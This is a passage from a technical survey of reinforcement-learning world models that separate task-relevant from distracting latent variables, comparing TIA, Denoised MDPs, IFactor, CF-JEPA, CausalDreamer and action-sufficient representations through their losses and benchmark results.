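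$$-\ln p(o_t\mid s^+_t,s^-_t)\;-\;\lambda_O\ln p(o_t\mid s^-_t)\;+\;\lambda_R\max_{p}\ln p(r_t\mid s^-_t)\;+\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}^-_t.$$

The first term is the error of the mixed image, and the last is Dreamer's usual KL term applied to $s^-$. The third term is adversarial, with a small network learning to predict the reward from $s^-$ while the distractor branch learns to make that prediction fail. A branch that stored nothing would achieve this trivially and leave $s^+$ to encode the whole image. The second term prevents this by also making the distractor branch reconstruct the image on its own.

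The second and third terms have opposing effects, and Fu and colleagues describe two ways the balance between them can fail. If the distractor branch takes over the reconstruction, including the robot, the policy learns almost nothing. Its rewards are then close to random, so the adversarial term gets little training signal. If the task branch takes over instead, TIA becomes an ordinary Dreamer. On the Control Suite, they set $\lambda_O$ separately for different tasks, from 0.25 for the walker to 2.5 for a finger that spins an object, but they used one setting for all six Atari games they tried.

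When the balance held, the two branches separated signal from noise. In a test where the agent moves a blue block to a red goal among other blocks, Dreamer often reconstructed a yellow distractor in place of the blue block, while TIA's task branch isolated the blue block and the goal. Reward predictions from TIA's distractor branch were about as poor as always guessing the average reward.

The noise branch did not by itself protect the agent from new kinds of background. Fu and colleagues trained agents with videos of driving and tested them with videos of people walking dogs. Both TIA and Dreamer kept their returns, though Dreamer's were lower. When both had trained on white noise instead, their returns fell by about half or more on all three tasks. On Hopper Stand, for example, TIA fell from 745 to 355 and Dreamer from 770 to 357. The variety of the training videos therefore seems to have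 mattered more for transfer than the noise branch did.

### Shaking cameras and separate targets

A pixel mask works when the robot and the background can be drawn as separate layers. It fails when one disturbance affects both layers. Suppose the camera moves and the whole image shifts three pixels to the right. The mask can choose which decoded image to show at each pixel, but it can't shift either image. The task decoder has to draw the robot three pixels further right, so $s^+$, the state that the policy uses, has to contain the shift. The distractor decoder has to move the background by the same amount, so $s^-$ has to contain it too. The two states therefore change together, although TIA assumes that they evolve independently.

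A background patch that disturbs the reward sensor causes a different problem. The patch helps predict the reward, so the adversarial term drives it out of the distractor branch. Wang and colleagues report that TIA could not cleanly separate either kind of noise in their Control Suite tests.

They also saw TIA fail on Reacher Easy with video backgrounds. A simplified version of the task shows why. Let the arm point at angle $\theta$ and the ball lie at angle $\phi$ on a circle, with a reward that depends only on $\theta-\phi$. If $\phi$ is uniformly random and the arm moves without regard to it, the difference is uniformly random for every $\theta$. Then

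$$I(r;\theta)=0,\qquad I(r;\phi)=0,\qquad I(r;\theta,\phi)>0.$$

The arm's angle alone does not predict the reward, although the two angles together determine it. The distractor branch can therefore store the arm without an adversarial penalty, and doing so reduces its reconstruction error. In Cheetah Run, storing the body in that branch would incur a penalty, because the body's speed predicts the reward.

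Fu and colleagues nevertheless report that TIA reduced the loss of return that video backgrounds cause on Reacher Easy. The two findings are compatible because a policy can do well with a messy split as long as $s^+$ also contains the arm and the ball.

### Two transition structures

Denoised MDPs separate signal from noise mainly through restrictions on how each part may evolve. The simpler structure has the parts $x$ and $y$ described earlier: $y$ evolves by itself, does not affect $x$, and only adds to the reward. The fuller structure has a third part $z$, for things that the agent can influence but that have no bearing on reward, such as the bird outside the curtain. Wang and colleagues write its dynamics as

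$$p(x_t\mid x_{t-1},a_{t-1}),\qquad p(y_t\mid y_{t-1}),\qquad p(z_t\mid x_t,y_t,z_{t-1},a_{t-1}).$$

The reward is still $r_x(x_t)+r_y(y_t)$. Everything may influence $z$, but $z$ influences only its own future and the image. The agent can drop $z$ because neither the reward nor the next value of $x$ depends on it. In the simpler structure, the bird would have to be part of $x$, since actions cannot affect $y$.

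A single decoder $p(o_t\mid x_t,y_t,z_t)$ reconstructs the image from all the parts. It can take the robot's pose from $x$ and the camera's shift from $y$, and draw the robot in the shifted position. The model can therefore represent a shaking camera without putting the shake into $x$.

The encoders have fewer restrictions than the dynamics:

$$q(x_t\mid x_{t-1},y_{t-1},z_{t-1},o_t,a_{t-1}),\quad q(y_t\mid x_{t-1},y_{t-1},z_{t-1},o_t,a_{t-1}),\quad q(z_t\mid x_t,y_t,o_t,a_{t-1}).$$

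The encoder for $x$ uses the previous noise as well as the image, because the agent needs an estimate of the camera's position to work out where the arm is.

### Why the noise has to be cheaper to store

These structures leave the choice of $x$ wide open. A model that puts the entire state in $x$ and keeps $y$ and $z$ constant satisfies all the equations. It predicts images and rewards as well as any other factorisation does, and it removes no noise. Wang and colleagues therefore look for the $x$ that carries the least information about the observations. They add $c\cdot I(x;o\mid a)$ to the usual variational loss, with $c\ge0$ and with $x$, $o$ and $a$ standing for whole sequences. When the encoders match the model, this mutual information equals the smallest possible KL term for $x$, so the addition amounts to multiplying $\mathrm{KL}_x$ by $1+c$. In practice they minimise a rescaled version,

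$$L_{\text{recon}}+\alpha\,(\mathrm{KL}_x+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}_y+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}_z),\qquad \alpha>0,\quad 0<\beta\le1,$$

where $L_{\text{recon}}$ includes the errors in both image and reward. The weight $\beta$ corresponds to $1/(1+c)$. Changing $\alpha$ is equivalent to changing the variance that the model assumes for images and rewards.

Suppose that recording a background video takes 20 nats per frame beyond what the model could predict. (A nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits.) The decoder can reconstruct the background equally well from $x$ or $y$. At $\beta=1$ the penalty is also the same for both, so training doesn't favor storing the video in one over the other. At $\beta=1/8$, the value for RoboDesk, the penalty per frame is $20\alpha$ for storing the video in $x$ but only $2.5\alpha$ for storing it in $y$.

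Because of the discount, the model may also put things in $y$ that belong in $x$. The dynamics of $y$ do not include the action, so they predict the arm less well. Suppose the image adds 4 nats about the arm when the model knows the action and 10 nats when it does not. At $\beta=1/8$, the penalty for encoding the arm is $4\alpha$ in $x$ and $1.25\alpha$ in $y$, which favours $y$, the branch that the policy can't see. Wang and colleagues' implementation works against this by exempting the first 3 nats of $\mathrm{KL}_x$, but not of the noise terms, from the penalty. In this example, the exemption reduces the penalty for encoding the arm in $x$ to $\alpha$. They also found that a larger $\beta$ often worked better in environments without noise, where moving information out of $x$ has little benefit.

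Training cycles through three steps. First, the agent chooses actions based on the encoded $x$ and records what happens. The model then learns from these recordings with the loss above. Finally, the policy learns from sequences of $x$, actions and the average predicted $r_x$, either with a standard algorithm such as Soft Actor-Critic or by training on sequences generated by the model, as Dreamer does.

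### What the branches captured

Wang and colleagues used the simpler structure for their main experiments. It took 23 hours to train, compared with 26 for the fuller structure on the same Control Suite task and machine. The fuller structure also performed somewhat worse in several variants of Cheetah Run, perhaps because it has more components to fit. *Denoised MDPs* offers a way to separate controllable but irrelevant variables, but most of its evidence comes from models without that separation. A later system, *CausalDreamer* (2026), adds a four-way split to a world model that has already been trained.

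Wang and colleagues checked what each branch had stored by decoding images while one branch varied and the other stayed fixed, so whatever changed between frames was information from the varying branch.

| Test | Denoised MDP, signal | Denoised MDP, noise | TIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDesk | arm, green button, its light, green hue of the screen | video content, camera movement, lighting | noise branch captured nothing |
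| Control Suite, video background | the moving body | background | failed on Reacher Easy |
| Control Suite, sensor noise | the moving body | background, including the disturbing patch | no clean separation |
| Control Suite, camera jitter | the moving body | background and camera movement | no clean separation |

On RoboDesk, the Denoised MDP split one object, the television, between its branches. It encoded the hue in $x$, because the button controls the hue, and the pictures in $y$. A mask could not have separated the two, since both are properties of the same pixels.

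The images come from selected clips and show only things that move. The ball in Reacher stays in one place during an episode, so $x$ may still encode it even though it does not appear in the changing part of the signal image. The same applies to a block on the desk that the arm never touches. A separate test confirms that the encoder retained information about the arm. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned several encoders to predict the positions of the robot's joints from single RoboDesk images, using between 5,000 and 150,000 labelled examples. The Denoised MDP's encoder had the lowest error across a wide range of training-set sizes.

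TIA's failures had at least two causes. Wang and colleagues noticed that its returns sometimes dropped sharply during training, often just as the adversarial loss spiked and the distractor branch stopped contributing to the image. Other drops came without a spike, and Wang and colleagues suspect that TIA's structure could not represent the noise in those cases.

*AD3* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) argues that TIA and Denoised MDPs are both poorly suited to distractors that look like the agent, such as a second robot moving in the background, because TIA's two branches can easily swap roles and the transition structures of Denoised MDPs are not enough to tell two similar robots apart. Similar distractors can sometimes be separated, however, as IFactor did with a second, randomly moving cartpole. *AD3* instead infers an "implicit action" for the distractor. One network receives two successive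 latent states and the agent's action, and produces a code for the change that the action does not explain. A second network predicts the later state from the earlier one, the action and the code. The code is limited to a few categories, so it can't simply copy the later state. The noise branch then uses the code in place of the agent's action. When the researchers supplied the distractor's true actions, the separation was nearly optimal, which suggests that the difficulty lies in inferring those actions.

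### Splitting the latent state without reconstructing images

All the methods so far reconstruct pixels and learn from rewards. *Disentangled (Un)Controllable Features* (Kooi, Hoogendoorn and Francois-Lavet, 2022) trains its encoder without either. One network predicts the controllable part $s^c$ from the action and the whole latent state, and another predicts the uncontrollable part $s^u$ only from its previous value. Features that depend on the action are hard to predict without it, so training tends to keep them out of $s^u$.

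An encoder that gave every image the same code would make both predictions perfect, a failure known as collapse. To prevent this, Kooi and colleagues add a contrastive loss that pushes the codes of different images apart. Uncontrollable features can be predicted equally well with or without the action, so the encoder could still include them in $s^c$. They therefore train an adversarial network to predict $s^u$ from $s^c$, and train the encoder to make those predictions worse.

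In a set of over 25 million possible mazes, $s^c$ encoded the agent's position and $s^u$ the walls. The agent planned three steps ahead by predicting only $s^c$ and holding $s^u$ fixed, and it performed better than without planning. It still used the walls, because they determine whether a move succeeds. Kooi and colleagues acknowledge that their environments have simple dynamics and that they chose settings by inspecting plots of the latent state. They also expect the distinction between controllable and uncontrollable to be less clear in more complex environments.

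*CF-JEPA*, published in October 2026, applies a similar split to a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a model that predicts the features of the next image instead of its pixels. It learns from recorded images and actions without rewards. Its latent state has 192 numbers, 128 for $s^c$ and 64 for $s^u$, and its loss is

$$L_{\text{fwd}}+\lambda L_{\text{inv}}+L_{\text{adv}}+0.09\,L_{\text{SIGReg}}.$$

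The forward term measures errors in predicting the next latent state, using the action only to predict $s^c$. The second term trains an inverse model on $s^c$. The third trains another inverse model on $s^u$ but reverses the gradient that reaches the encoder, so the encoder learns to make that model's predictions fail. SIGReg prevents collapse by pushing the distribution of latent states towards a Gaussian with equal spread in all directions.

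This adversary penalizes information about the action in $s^u$, whereas Kooi and colleagues' adversary guards against the opposite leak. CF-JEPA has no term that explicitly penalizes distractors in $s^c$. It also cannot use $s^u$ to predict $s^c$, so in a set of changing mazes, $s^c$ would have to include the walls for the model to predict the agent's movement correctly.

To act, the agent encodes an image of its goal and searches for actions that bring the predicted $s^c$ close to the goal's $s^c$. It plans five actions at a time, refining 300 candidate sequences over 30 rounds. The paper compares CF-JEPA with LeWM and SMWM. LeWM, which CF-JEPA builds on, has no split and no inverse model. SMWM trains an inverse model on the whole latent state and has no SIGReg term. The table gives success rates without distractors and with two coloured rectangles in view.

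| Task | LeWM, clean | SMWM, clean | CF-JEPA, clean | LeWM, distractors | SMWM, distractors | CF-JEPA, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| PushT (pushing a block) | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Cube (robot arm) | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| TwoRoom (navigation) | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

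The clean scores for LeWM and SMWM come from their own papers. With two rectangles, CF-JEPA clearly beat SMWM only on Reacher, where the thin arm covers little of the image. On the other three tasks, an inverse model without any split did about as well. With more rectangles, CF-JEPA also beat SMWM on PushT and TwoRoom. It succeeded in 57 per cent of PushT trials with 64 rectangles, compared with 27 per cent for SMWM, and in 82 per cent of TwoRoom trials with 32 rectangles, compared with 46 per cent. The cube task showed no such gap even with 128 rectangles, but its controller hardly needs the current image.

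In another test, the robot had to perceive its own arm while moving a cube it already held, with 16 rectangles in view. When the cube had to end up within 6 centimetres of the goal, CF-JEPA succeeded in 83 per cent of trials and SMWM in 79 per cent. When it had to end up within 2 centimetres, the rates were 35 and 22 per cent, and CF-JEPA's rate had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points over three seeds.

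The latent states on Reacher help to explain the results. A decoder trained afterwards could draw the arm from CF-JEPA's $s^c$, but only a blur from $s^u$ and no arm at all from the other two models. The paper also reports the participation ratio,

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances of the latent states along their principal directions. It is 1 if all the variation lies along a single direction and equals the number of dimensions if the variation is evenly spread. With two rectangles it fell from 48.2 to 2.2 for LeWM, from 3.7 to 1.0 for SMWM, and from 42.3 to 12.9 for CF-JEPA.

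On PushT, CF-JEPA did better with rectangles than without them. The paper attributes this to SIGReg, which forces the model to fill $s^u$ even when the scene contains nothing uncontrollable, so some useful information ends up there. Consistent with this, the block's position and angle were easier to read from $s^c$ after training with rectangles ($R^2$ rose by 0.10 and 0.07). The model trained with rectangles also scored 0.87 in the clean environment, against 0.78 for the model trained without them. Reserving a fixed share of the latent state for noise can therefore hurt performance when there is little noise to store.

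CF-JEPA was trained and tested with the same kind of distractor rectangles, so its results show that it can learn a usable state amid distractors, but not that it can handle unfamiliar ones. The paper acknowledges that it used only one family of distractors, all in simulation, and proposes trials on a real robot.

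## World models with four groups of latent variables

In TIA and the simpler Denoised MDP, neither branch can influence the other, so a cart and the pole hinged to it must share a branch. IFactor divides the latent state into four groups, according to whether the variables are controllable and whether they are relevant to reward, and lets some groups influence others at the next time step. CausalDreamer (October 2026) adds the same four groups to a large pretrained video model.

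### Four transition models

Liu and colleagues give each group in IFactor its own transition model:

$$\begin{aligned}
&p_1(s^{ar}_t\mid s^r_{t-1},a_{t-1}),\qquad &&p_2(s^{\bar a r}_t\mid s^r_{t-1}),\\
&p_3(s^{a\bar r}_t\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1}),\qquad &&p_4(s^{\bar a\bar r}_t\mid s_{t-1}).
\end{aligned}$$

Here $s^r$ stands for the two reward-relevant groups together and $s$ for the whole latent state. Only the two controllable groups receive the action.

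The reward-relevant groups can depend only on earlier reward-relevant variables and the action, which follows from the definition of reward relevance. If an ornament hanging from a car's mirror could disturb the steering a moment later, it would affect the reward through the steering and would therefore be reward-relevant itself. Reward-relevant variables can still affect reward-irrelevant ones, as when a turn of the car sets the ornament swinging.

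As a result, the model can predict $s^r_t$ and the reward from $s^r_{t-1}$ and the action alone, and IFactor trains its policy on sequences generated this way. The restriction also brings variables with a delayed effect on the reward into $s^r$. A wall in a maze may not affect the present reward, but it determines whether the next move succeeds. If $s^r$ contains the agent's position but not the wall, $p_1$ predicts the next position badly, so training favors including the wall in $s^r$ too.

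The pole no longer has to share a group with the cart, because $p_2$ can predict the pole's angle from its previous angle and the cart's previous position. Liu and colleagues argue that driving also requires this kind of dependence between groups, because other cars respond to the driver's position. IFactor can also handle wind that moves both a boat and the flags on the shore. It can put the flags in $s^{\bar a\bar r}$, whose next value may depend on the wind and which the policy never receives.

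IFactor's encoders take the same inputs as the transition models, plus the current image. Liu and colleagues object that the encoders in Wang and colleagues' Denoised MDP take more inputs, which could carry old noise into $x$ and make $y$ respond to actions. Restricting the inputs also lets a trained IFactor agent act with only the two reward-relevant encoders running.

The restriction could be a disadvantage when the camera shakes, because IFactor's reward-relevant encoders have to infer the shift from the current image unless they store the camera's position themselves.

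### The training objective

IFactor's training maximises the average of

$$\ln p(o_t\mid s_t)+\ln p(r_t\mid s^r_t)-\sum_{i=1}^{4}\beta_i\,\mathrm{KL}_i+\lambda_1(I_1-I_2)+\lambda_2(I_3-I_4).$$

The decoder reconstructs the image from all four groups but predicts the reward only from $s^r$. Each $\mathrm{KL}_i$ compares one group's encoder with its transition model, and the weight $\beta_i$ sets the penalty for storing unpredictable information in that group.

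These terms already sort much of the information into the right groups. Suppose the agent moves an arm left or right at random, so that the direction carries $\ln 2\approx0.69$ nats of information. A controllable group receives the action and can predict the direction, so storing it adds no penalty. An uncontrollable group has to get the direction from the image, which adds a penalty of $0.69\,\beta_i$ per step. The penalty is therefore smaller when the arm is stored in a controllable group, and if the arm affects the reward, that group has to be $s^{ar}$ so that the reward decoder can use it.

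Liu and colleagues recommend equal weights for the four KL terms when the goal is to recover the true variables. When training policies in noisy environments, they give the irrelevant groups lower weights than the relevant ones. With video backgrounds, the weights are 1 for the relevant groups and 0.25 for the irrelevant ones. On RoboDesk, they are 2 and 0.25, the same eight-to-one ratio that Wang and colleagues used there.

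The last two terms turn the tests for reward relevance and control into training signals. Their four quantities are

$$\begin{aligned}
I_1&=I(R_t;\,s^r_t,C_t), & I_2&=I(R_t;\,s^{\bar r}_t,C_t),\\
I_3&=I(a_{t-1};\,s^a_t,s_{t-1}), & I_4&=I(a_{t-1};\,s^{\bar a}_t,s_{t-1}),
\end{aligned}$$

where $C_t=(a_{t-1},a_t,s^r_{t-1})$. Maximising $I_1-I_2$ makes the reward-relevant groups informative about the return and the other two less so. Maximising $I_3-I_4$ does the same for the controllable groups and the last action.

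The tests hold the previous state fixed, so they call for conditional mutual information, which is harder to estimate. Liu and colleagues avoid it with the identity

$$I(R_t;s^r_t\mid C_t)=I(R_t;s^r_t,C_t)-I(R_t;C_t).$$

The same identity holds for $s^{\bar r}_t$, and subtracting one identity from the other cancels $I(R_t;C_t)$. The difference $I_1-I_2$ therefore equals the difference between the conditional quantities. Training blocks gradients through the previous state, so it can improve the contrasts only by changing the current groups.

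IFactor differs from TIA in this conditioning. TIA's adversarial term would tend to push the swinging ornament out of the noise branch because the ornament's movement correlates with the reward. IFactor penalises the ornament only if it adds information about the return beyond what the actions and the previous reward-relevant variables provide.

### Estimating mutual information during training

IFactor estimates each of the four quantities with a separate neural network $T$, using the formula

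$$I(X;Y)=\sup_T\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{p(x,y)}[T(x,y)]-\ln\mathbb{E}_{p(x)p(y)}\big[e^{T(x,y)}\big]\Big\}.$$

The first average runs over pairs that occurred together, and the second over pairs matched at random. If $X$ and $Y$ record the same coin toss, real pairs always agree, while random pairs agree half the time. The best $T$ is $\ln2$ when the pair agrees and a large negative number when it disagrees. The first average is then $\ln2$ and the second term is close to zero, which gives the correct 0.69 nats.

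In each round, the agent records new experience and encodes a batch of it. IFactor trains the four estimators for several steps, then freezes them and updates the encoders, transition models and decoders with the full objective. Finally, it trains the policy on generated sequences of $s^r$.

The estimators for $I_2$ and $I_4$ are trained to detect information that the encoder is trained to remove. With unlimited data, the formula cannot exceed the true mutual information for any $T$, but a poor $T$ can make it much too low. The encoder can therefore reduce the penalty by storing information in a form that the estimator has not yet learned to detect, so a low estimate of $I_2$ is weak evidence that the irrelevant groups contain no information about the return.

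### What happens without the mutual-information terms

Liu and colleagues removed both contrasts in two environments. Returns fell considerably on Reacher Easy with video backgrounds and a shaking camera, and training became less stable on RoboDesk. They also report that information from different groups of latent variables became entangled.

The experiment removes both contrasts together, so it doesn't isolate the contribution of either. The estimates recorded on Reacher suggest that the action contrast contributed more. Both $I_1-I_2$ and $I_3-I_4$ rose during training even without the extra terms, but $I_3-I_4$ rose much faster with them. Liu and colleagues attribute the better returns to this faster rise.

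Most of IFactor's Control Suite results do not use these terms. Liu and colleagues set $\lambda_1=\lambda_2=0$ in 11 of the 12 combinations of task and noise, and used 0.1 only for Reacher with the shaking camera. They found that larger values could harm learning. In the other 11 combinations, the reconstruction, reward and KL terms alone separated the variables.

Liu and colleagues trained additional decoders on separate groups to check what each group encoded in the Control Suite. A decoder given only $s^{ar}$ reconstructed the body's movement incompletely, while one given both reward-relevant groups reconstructed it precisely. This fits IFactor's narrow definition of control, which places some of the body's position in the uncontrollable group.

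*Rethinking State Disentanglement in Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which proposes a rival method, includes new runs of IFactor on three control tasks. IFactor scored higher than the Denoised MDP on all three, but on two of them the difference was smaller than the spread between runs (145 ± 28 against 133 ± 5 on Cartpole Swingup, and 248 ± 105 against 222 ± 42 on Cheetah Run). DreamerV3, which has no separate groups, scored higher than IFactor on Cartpole Swingup, with an average of 167, and TIA scored higher on Cheetah Run, with an average of 352. In these runs, four groups had no consistent advantage over two groups or one.

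### Varying one group at a time

Liu and colleagues examined the groups in a cartpole environment with a second, randomly moving cartpole and an adjustable green light. When they varied only $s^{\bar a r}$ and decoded the result, the pole tilted while the cart stayed in place, although in the recorded video the pole moves along with the cart.

This test, a latent traversal, shows what information the decoder uses from a group, but the group may also contain information that the decoder ignores. Liu and colleagues therefore also used each estimated group to predict the true variables. An $R^2$ score of zero or below means that predictions from the group are no better than a constant guess.

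| True variable | From $s^{ar}$ | From $s^{\bar a r}$ | From $s^{a\bar r}$ | From $s^{\bar a\bar r}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart position | 0.91 | 0.36 | −0.04 | 0.29 |
| Pole angle | 0.28 | 0.80 | −0.02 | 0.47 |
| Green light | −0.02 | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Second cartpole | −0.03 | −0.09 | 0.00 | 0.93 |

The group for the second cartpole also contains a fair amount of information about the real pole. This does the policy little harm, because the two reward-relevant groups together predict the real cart and pole with a score of 0.97. The scores also indicate that these two groups contain almost no information about the distractors, which would otherwise reach the policy.

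The researchers gave the random parts of the four groups 2, 2, 1 and 4 numbers respectively, which suits a scene with one adjustable light and a second cartpole. A designer facing an unfamiliar scene would find it harder to choose suitable sizes. With a poor choice, a group might have no room for its own variables or have spare room for variables that belong in other groups.

### Adding four groups to a trained video model

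IFactor learns its groups together with the rest of the model, but larger world models often learn in two stages. First, a tokenizer learns to compress each video frame into a set of vectors. Then a dynamics model learns to predict these vectors from earlier frames and actions. *CausalDreamer* starts from a model of this kind, the 350-million-parameter MMBench2 world model, which follows the design of Dreamer 4. Its tokenizer turns a frame of 224 by 224 pixels into 64 vectors of 64 numbers each. The tokenizer learns only from images, so nothing in its training separates controllable from uncontrollable content.

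The researchers keep the tokenizer frozen and train four small networks, one for each group. Each network reads all 4,096 numbers and produces 1,024 of its own. The two networks for the controllable groups also receive the last action. A decoder $Q$ reconstructs the tokenizer's output $v_t$ from the four groups $s_t$, and a predictor $h$ estimates the reward from the two reward-relevant groups. The loss is the average of

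$$\|Q(s_t)-v_t\|^2+0.1\,\mathrm{CE}\big(h(s^{ar}_t,s^{\bar a r}_t),r_t\big),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, an error measure that is small when $h$ assigns high probability to the actual reward. Because the four groups have the same total size as the original vectors, the dynamics model can accept them without any change to its architecture. In the second stage, the researchers freeze the new networks and fine-tune the dynamics model to predict the groups in later frames.

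Supplying the action to two networks does not ensure that they store what the action changes. All four networks can read the arm's new position from the frame, which already shows the result of the action. In IFactor, an uncontrollable group that stored the arm would incur a KL penalty, but CausalDreamer's loss has no such term. Putting a different quarter of the original numbers into each group would make the reconstruction perfect. The decoder initially returns its input unchanged, which favours this solution early in training.

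The reward term has more influence, but it covers only the immediate reward. A maze wall affects where the agent will be next, so training IFactor's transition models encourages it to store the wall among the reward-relevant variables. CausalDreamer's loss doesn't involve predicting the next frame, so it doesn't encourage the four networks to do this.

The dynamics model doesn't preserve the separation either. As *CausalDreamer* acknowledges, the model can use the action to predict every group, and its reward predictor takes all four groups as input. CausalDreamer therefore rearranges the latent state without dropping any of it. Because the agent plans with the predicted rewards, a background stored in an irrelevant group can still affect the plan.

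To test the separation, the researchers rendered the same simulator states with two different backgrounds and measured how much of the resulting change in the latent variables fell in the reward-irrelevant groups. The share was 79 per cent on a ball-catching task and 74 per cent on a task with a finger that turns an object, compared with 44 and 46 per cent in the corresponding half of the tokenizer's original output. The new networks moved background information towards the irrelevant groups, although about a quarter of the change still reached the relevant ones. The researchers did not test whether a change that matters for reward stays within the relevant groups.

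### Planning on 20 tasks

The training data cover 200 tasks, with 260 episodes each. To plan, the agent samples 256 sequences of 32 actions, keeps the 32 with the highest predicted reward and samples new sequences around them. After four rounds, it carries out 16 actions and plans again. The researchers ran one episode on each of 20 random seeds per task and scaled the returns so that random actions score 0 and the best expert demonstration scores 1.

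Ten of the test tasks were in the training data. For these, the researchers also tested a control, which they fine-tuned for the same number of steps on the tokenizer's original output.

| Task seen in training | Pretrained | Control | CausalDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup-catch | 0.120 | 0.089 | 0.172 |
| finger-turn-easy | 0.067 | 0.108 | 0.237 |
| mw-push | 0.004 | 0.063 | −0.010 |
| ms-push-cube | 0.019 | 0.034 | 0.072 |
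| lunarlander-hover | 0.063 | −0.011 | 0.037 |
| og-point-maze | 0.524 | 0.385 | 0.398 |
| og-point-bottleneck | 0.447 | 0.401 | 0.494 |
| pygame-point-maze-var1 | 0.568 | 0.721 | 0.569 |
| pygame-pong | −0.083 | −0.145 | 0.007 |
| pygame-bird-attack | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.012 |
| Mean | 0.175 | 0.167 | 0.199 |

The 14 per cent improvement over the pretrained model depends heavily on the finger task. The two models' means over the other nine tasks are 0.195 and 0.187. The control suggests that additional training alone does not explain the gain, but its scores cover only the first ten seeds.

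The other ten tasks had no training data. Six were altered versions of tasks from the first set, and four took place in new environments.

| Unseen task | What is new | Pretrained | CausalDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup-catch-var1 | background | 0.088 | 0.175 |
| finger-turn-easy-var1 | background | 0.087 | 0.316 |
| ms-push-banana | object | 0.005 | 0.222 |
| og-point-var1 | maze layout | 0.260 | 0.240 |
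| og-point-var2 | maze layout | 0.388 | 0.363 |
| pygame-point-maze-var4 | maze layout | 0.647 | 0.527 |
| Mean of the six altered tasks | | 0.246 | 0.307 |
| pygame-reacher-easy | environment | 0.121 | 0.034 |
| pygame-dungeon-explorer1 | environment | 0.016 | −0.012 |
| pygame-foraging | environment | −0.095 | −0.341 |
| pygame-whirlpool | environment | 0.072 | 0.101 |
| Mean of the four new environments | | 0.028 | −0.055 |

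On the altered tasks, CausalDreamer's mean was 25 per cent higher than the pretrained model's. The gain came from the tasks with a new background or object, where its mean was 0.238 against 0.060. With a new maze layout, it did worse on all three tasks, with a mean of 0.377 against 0.432. The maze tasks test a different ability from ignoring a background, because the agent cannot control the walls but must consider them when choosing an action. The researchers report no control for the altered tasks, so additional training may account for part of the gain.

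In the new environments, neither model scored meaningfully above random actions. The low score on the foraging task exaggerates the shortfall, because random actions there earn about two thirds of the expert's return, so small differences in return become large differences in the scaled score. Excluding that task, the averages are still only 0.070 for the pretrained model and 0.041 for CausalDreamer. The researchers report no significance tests for these comparisons.

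### Loss weights, wrong labels and the need for rewards

Dividing the latent variables into more groups gives the designer more to tune. IFactor's objective has six weights, though Liu and colleagues usually set them in pairs. CausalDreamer avoids most of this tuning, but it lacks the terms that would enforce the division between controllable and uncontrollable variables.

| Model | Groups | Weights in the loss | Learns its groups with rewards? |
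|---|---|---|---|
| TIA | 2 | 3 | yes |
| Denoised MDP | 2 or 3 | 2 | yes |
| IFactor | 4 | 6 | yes |
| CausalDreamer | 4 | 1, plus automatic scaling during fine-tuning | yes |
| CF-JEPA | 2 | 2 | no |

How much a wrong label harms the policy depends on which variables the policy receives. On the Reacher task, Wang and colleagues found that TIA had put the robot's position in the noise branch and the background in the signal branch, so a policy that sees only the signal branch would receive the background but not the robot's position. IFactor gives its policy both reward-relevant groups, $s^{ar}$ and $s^{\bar a r}$, so only a mistake about reward relevance can remove something the policy needs. CausalDreamer's planner uses all four groups, so it loses no information when a label is wrong, but it also receives the distractors even when every label is correct.

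Mistakes about reward relevance are likely when rewards are rare. If every recorded reward is zero, the return is constant and both $I_1$ and $I_2$ are zero. Nothing in IFactor's objective then favors encoding the robot in the reward-relevant groups, and encoding it in the irrelevant groups adds a smaller penalty because their KL weights are lower. CausalDreamer uses rewards from 200 tasks, but its four networks receive no description of the current task, so they have to infer from the image and the last action which objects matter.

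*CF-JEPA* avoids this problem because it learns without rewards. But without rewards, it has no basis for separating the cart from the green light, since the agent controls both. When planning towards a goal image, it would try to match the light's brightness as well as the cart's position.

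## Action-sufficient representations and bisimulation

IFactor gives its policy every reward-relevant variable, whether or not the agent controls it. Two earlier approaches also use the reward alone to decide what to keep. An action-sufficient state representation (ASR) consists of the latent variables that affect present or future reward. Bisimulation instead groups whole states, putting two together if they give the same rewards and lead to the same groups under every action.

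### Working back from the reward

*Action-Sufficient State Representation Learning for Control with Structural Constraints* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) defines ASRs recursively on the causal graph. A variable $s_{i,t}$ belongs to the ASR if it has an arrow to the next reward $r_{t+1}$ or to the next value of a variable in the ASR. The set can be found by starting with the variables that have an arrow to the reward, then repeatedly adding those with an arrow to a variable already in the set until none remain.

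The paper's example has three latent variables. Both $s_2$ and $s_3$ have arrows to the next reward, $s_3$ also has an arrow to the next $s_2$, and the action has no arrow to $s_3$. The search starts with $s_2$ and $s_3$. No arrow leads from $s_1$ to either of them, so the search stops and the ASR is $(s_2,s_3)$. It includes $s_3$ even though the agent cannot directly control it, because the definition does not require control. If we deleted the arrow from $s_3$ to the reward, $s_3$ would still belong, because it affects $s_2$ one step later, which affects the reward one step after that.

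Under the Markov and faithfulness assumptions, Huang and colleagues prove that a variable belongs to the ASR exactly when it passes a statistical test. This test is the same as IFactor's test for reward relevance, except for how time steps are numbered. The ASR therefore corresponds to IFactor's two reward-relevant groups combined, and like them it can include variables that never change the best action.

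### Learning the arrows and the variables together

To learn the graph from images, Huang and colleagues write each arrow as an entry in a mask:

$$\begin{aligned}
o_t&=f(D_{s\to o}\odot s_t,\;e_t),\\
r_{t+1}&=g(D_{s\to r}\odot s_t,\;D_{a\to r}\odot a_t,\;\epsilon_{t+1}),\\
s_{i,t+1}&=h_i(D_{s\to s_i}\odot s_t,\;D_{a\to s_i}\odot a_t,\;\eta_{i,t+1}).
\end{aligned}$$

Each $D$ consists of zeros and ones, and $e$, $\epsilon$ and $\eta$ are noise. Multiplying a variable by zero removes it from the function's inputs, which deletes its arrow. In the three-variable example, $D_{s\to r}=(0,1,1)$.

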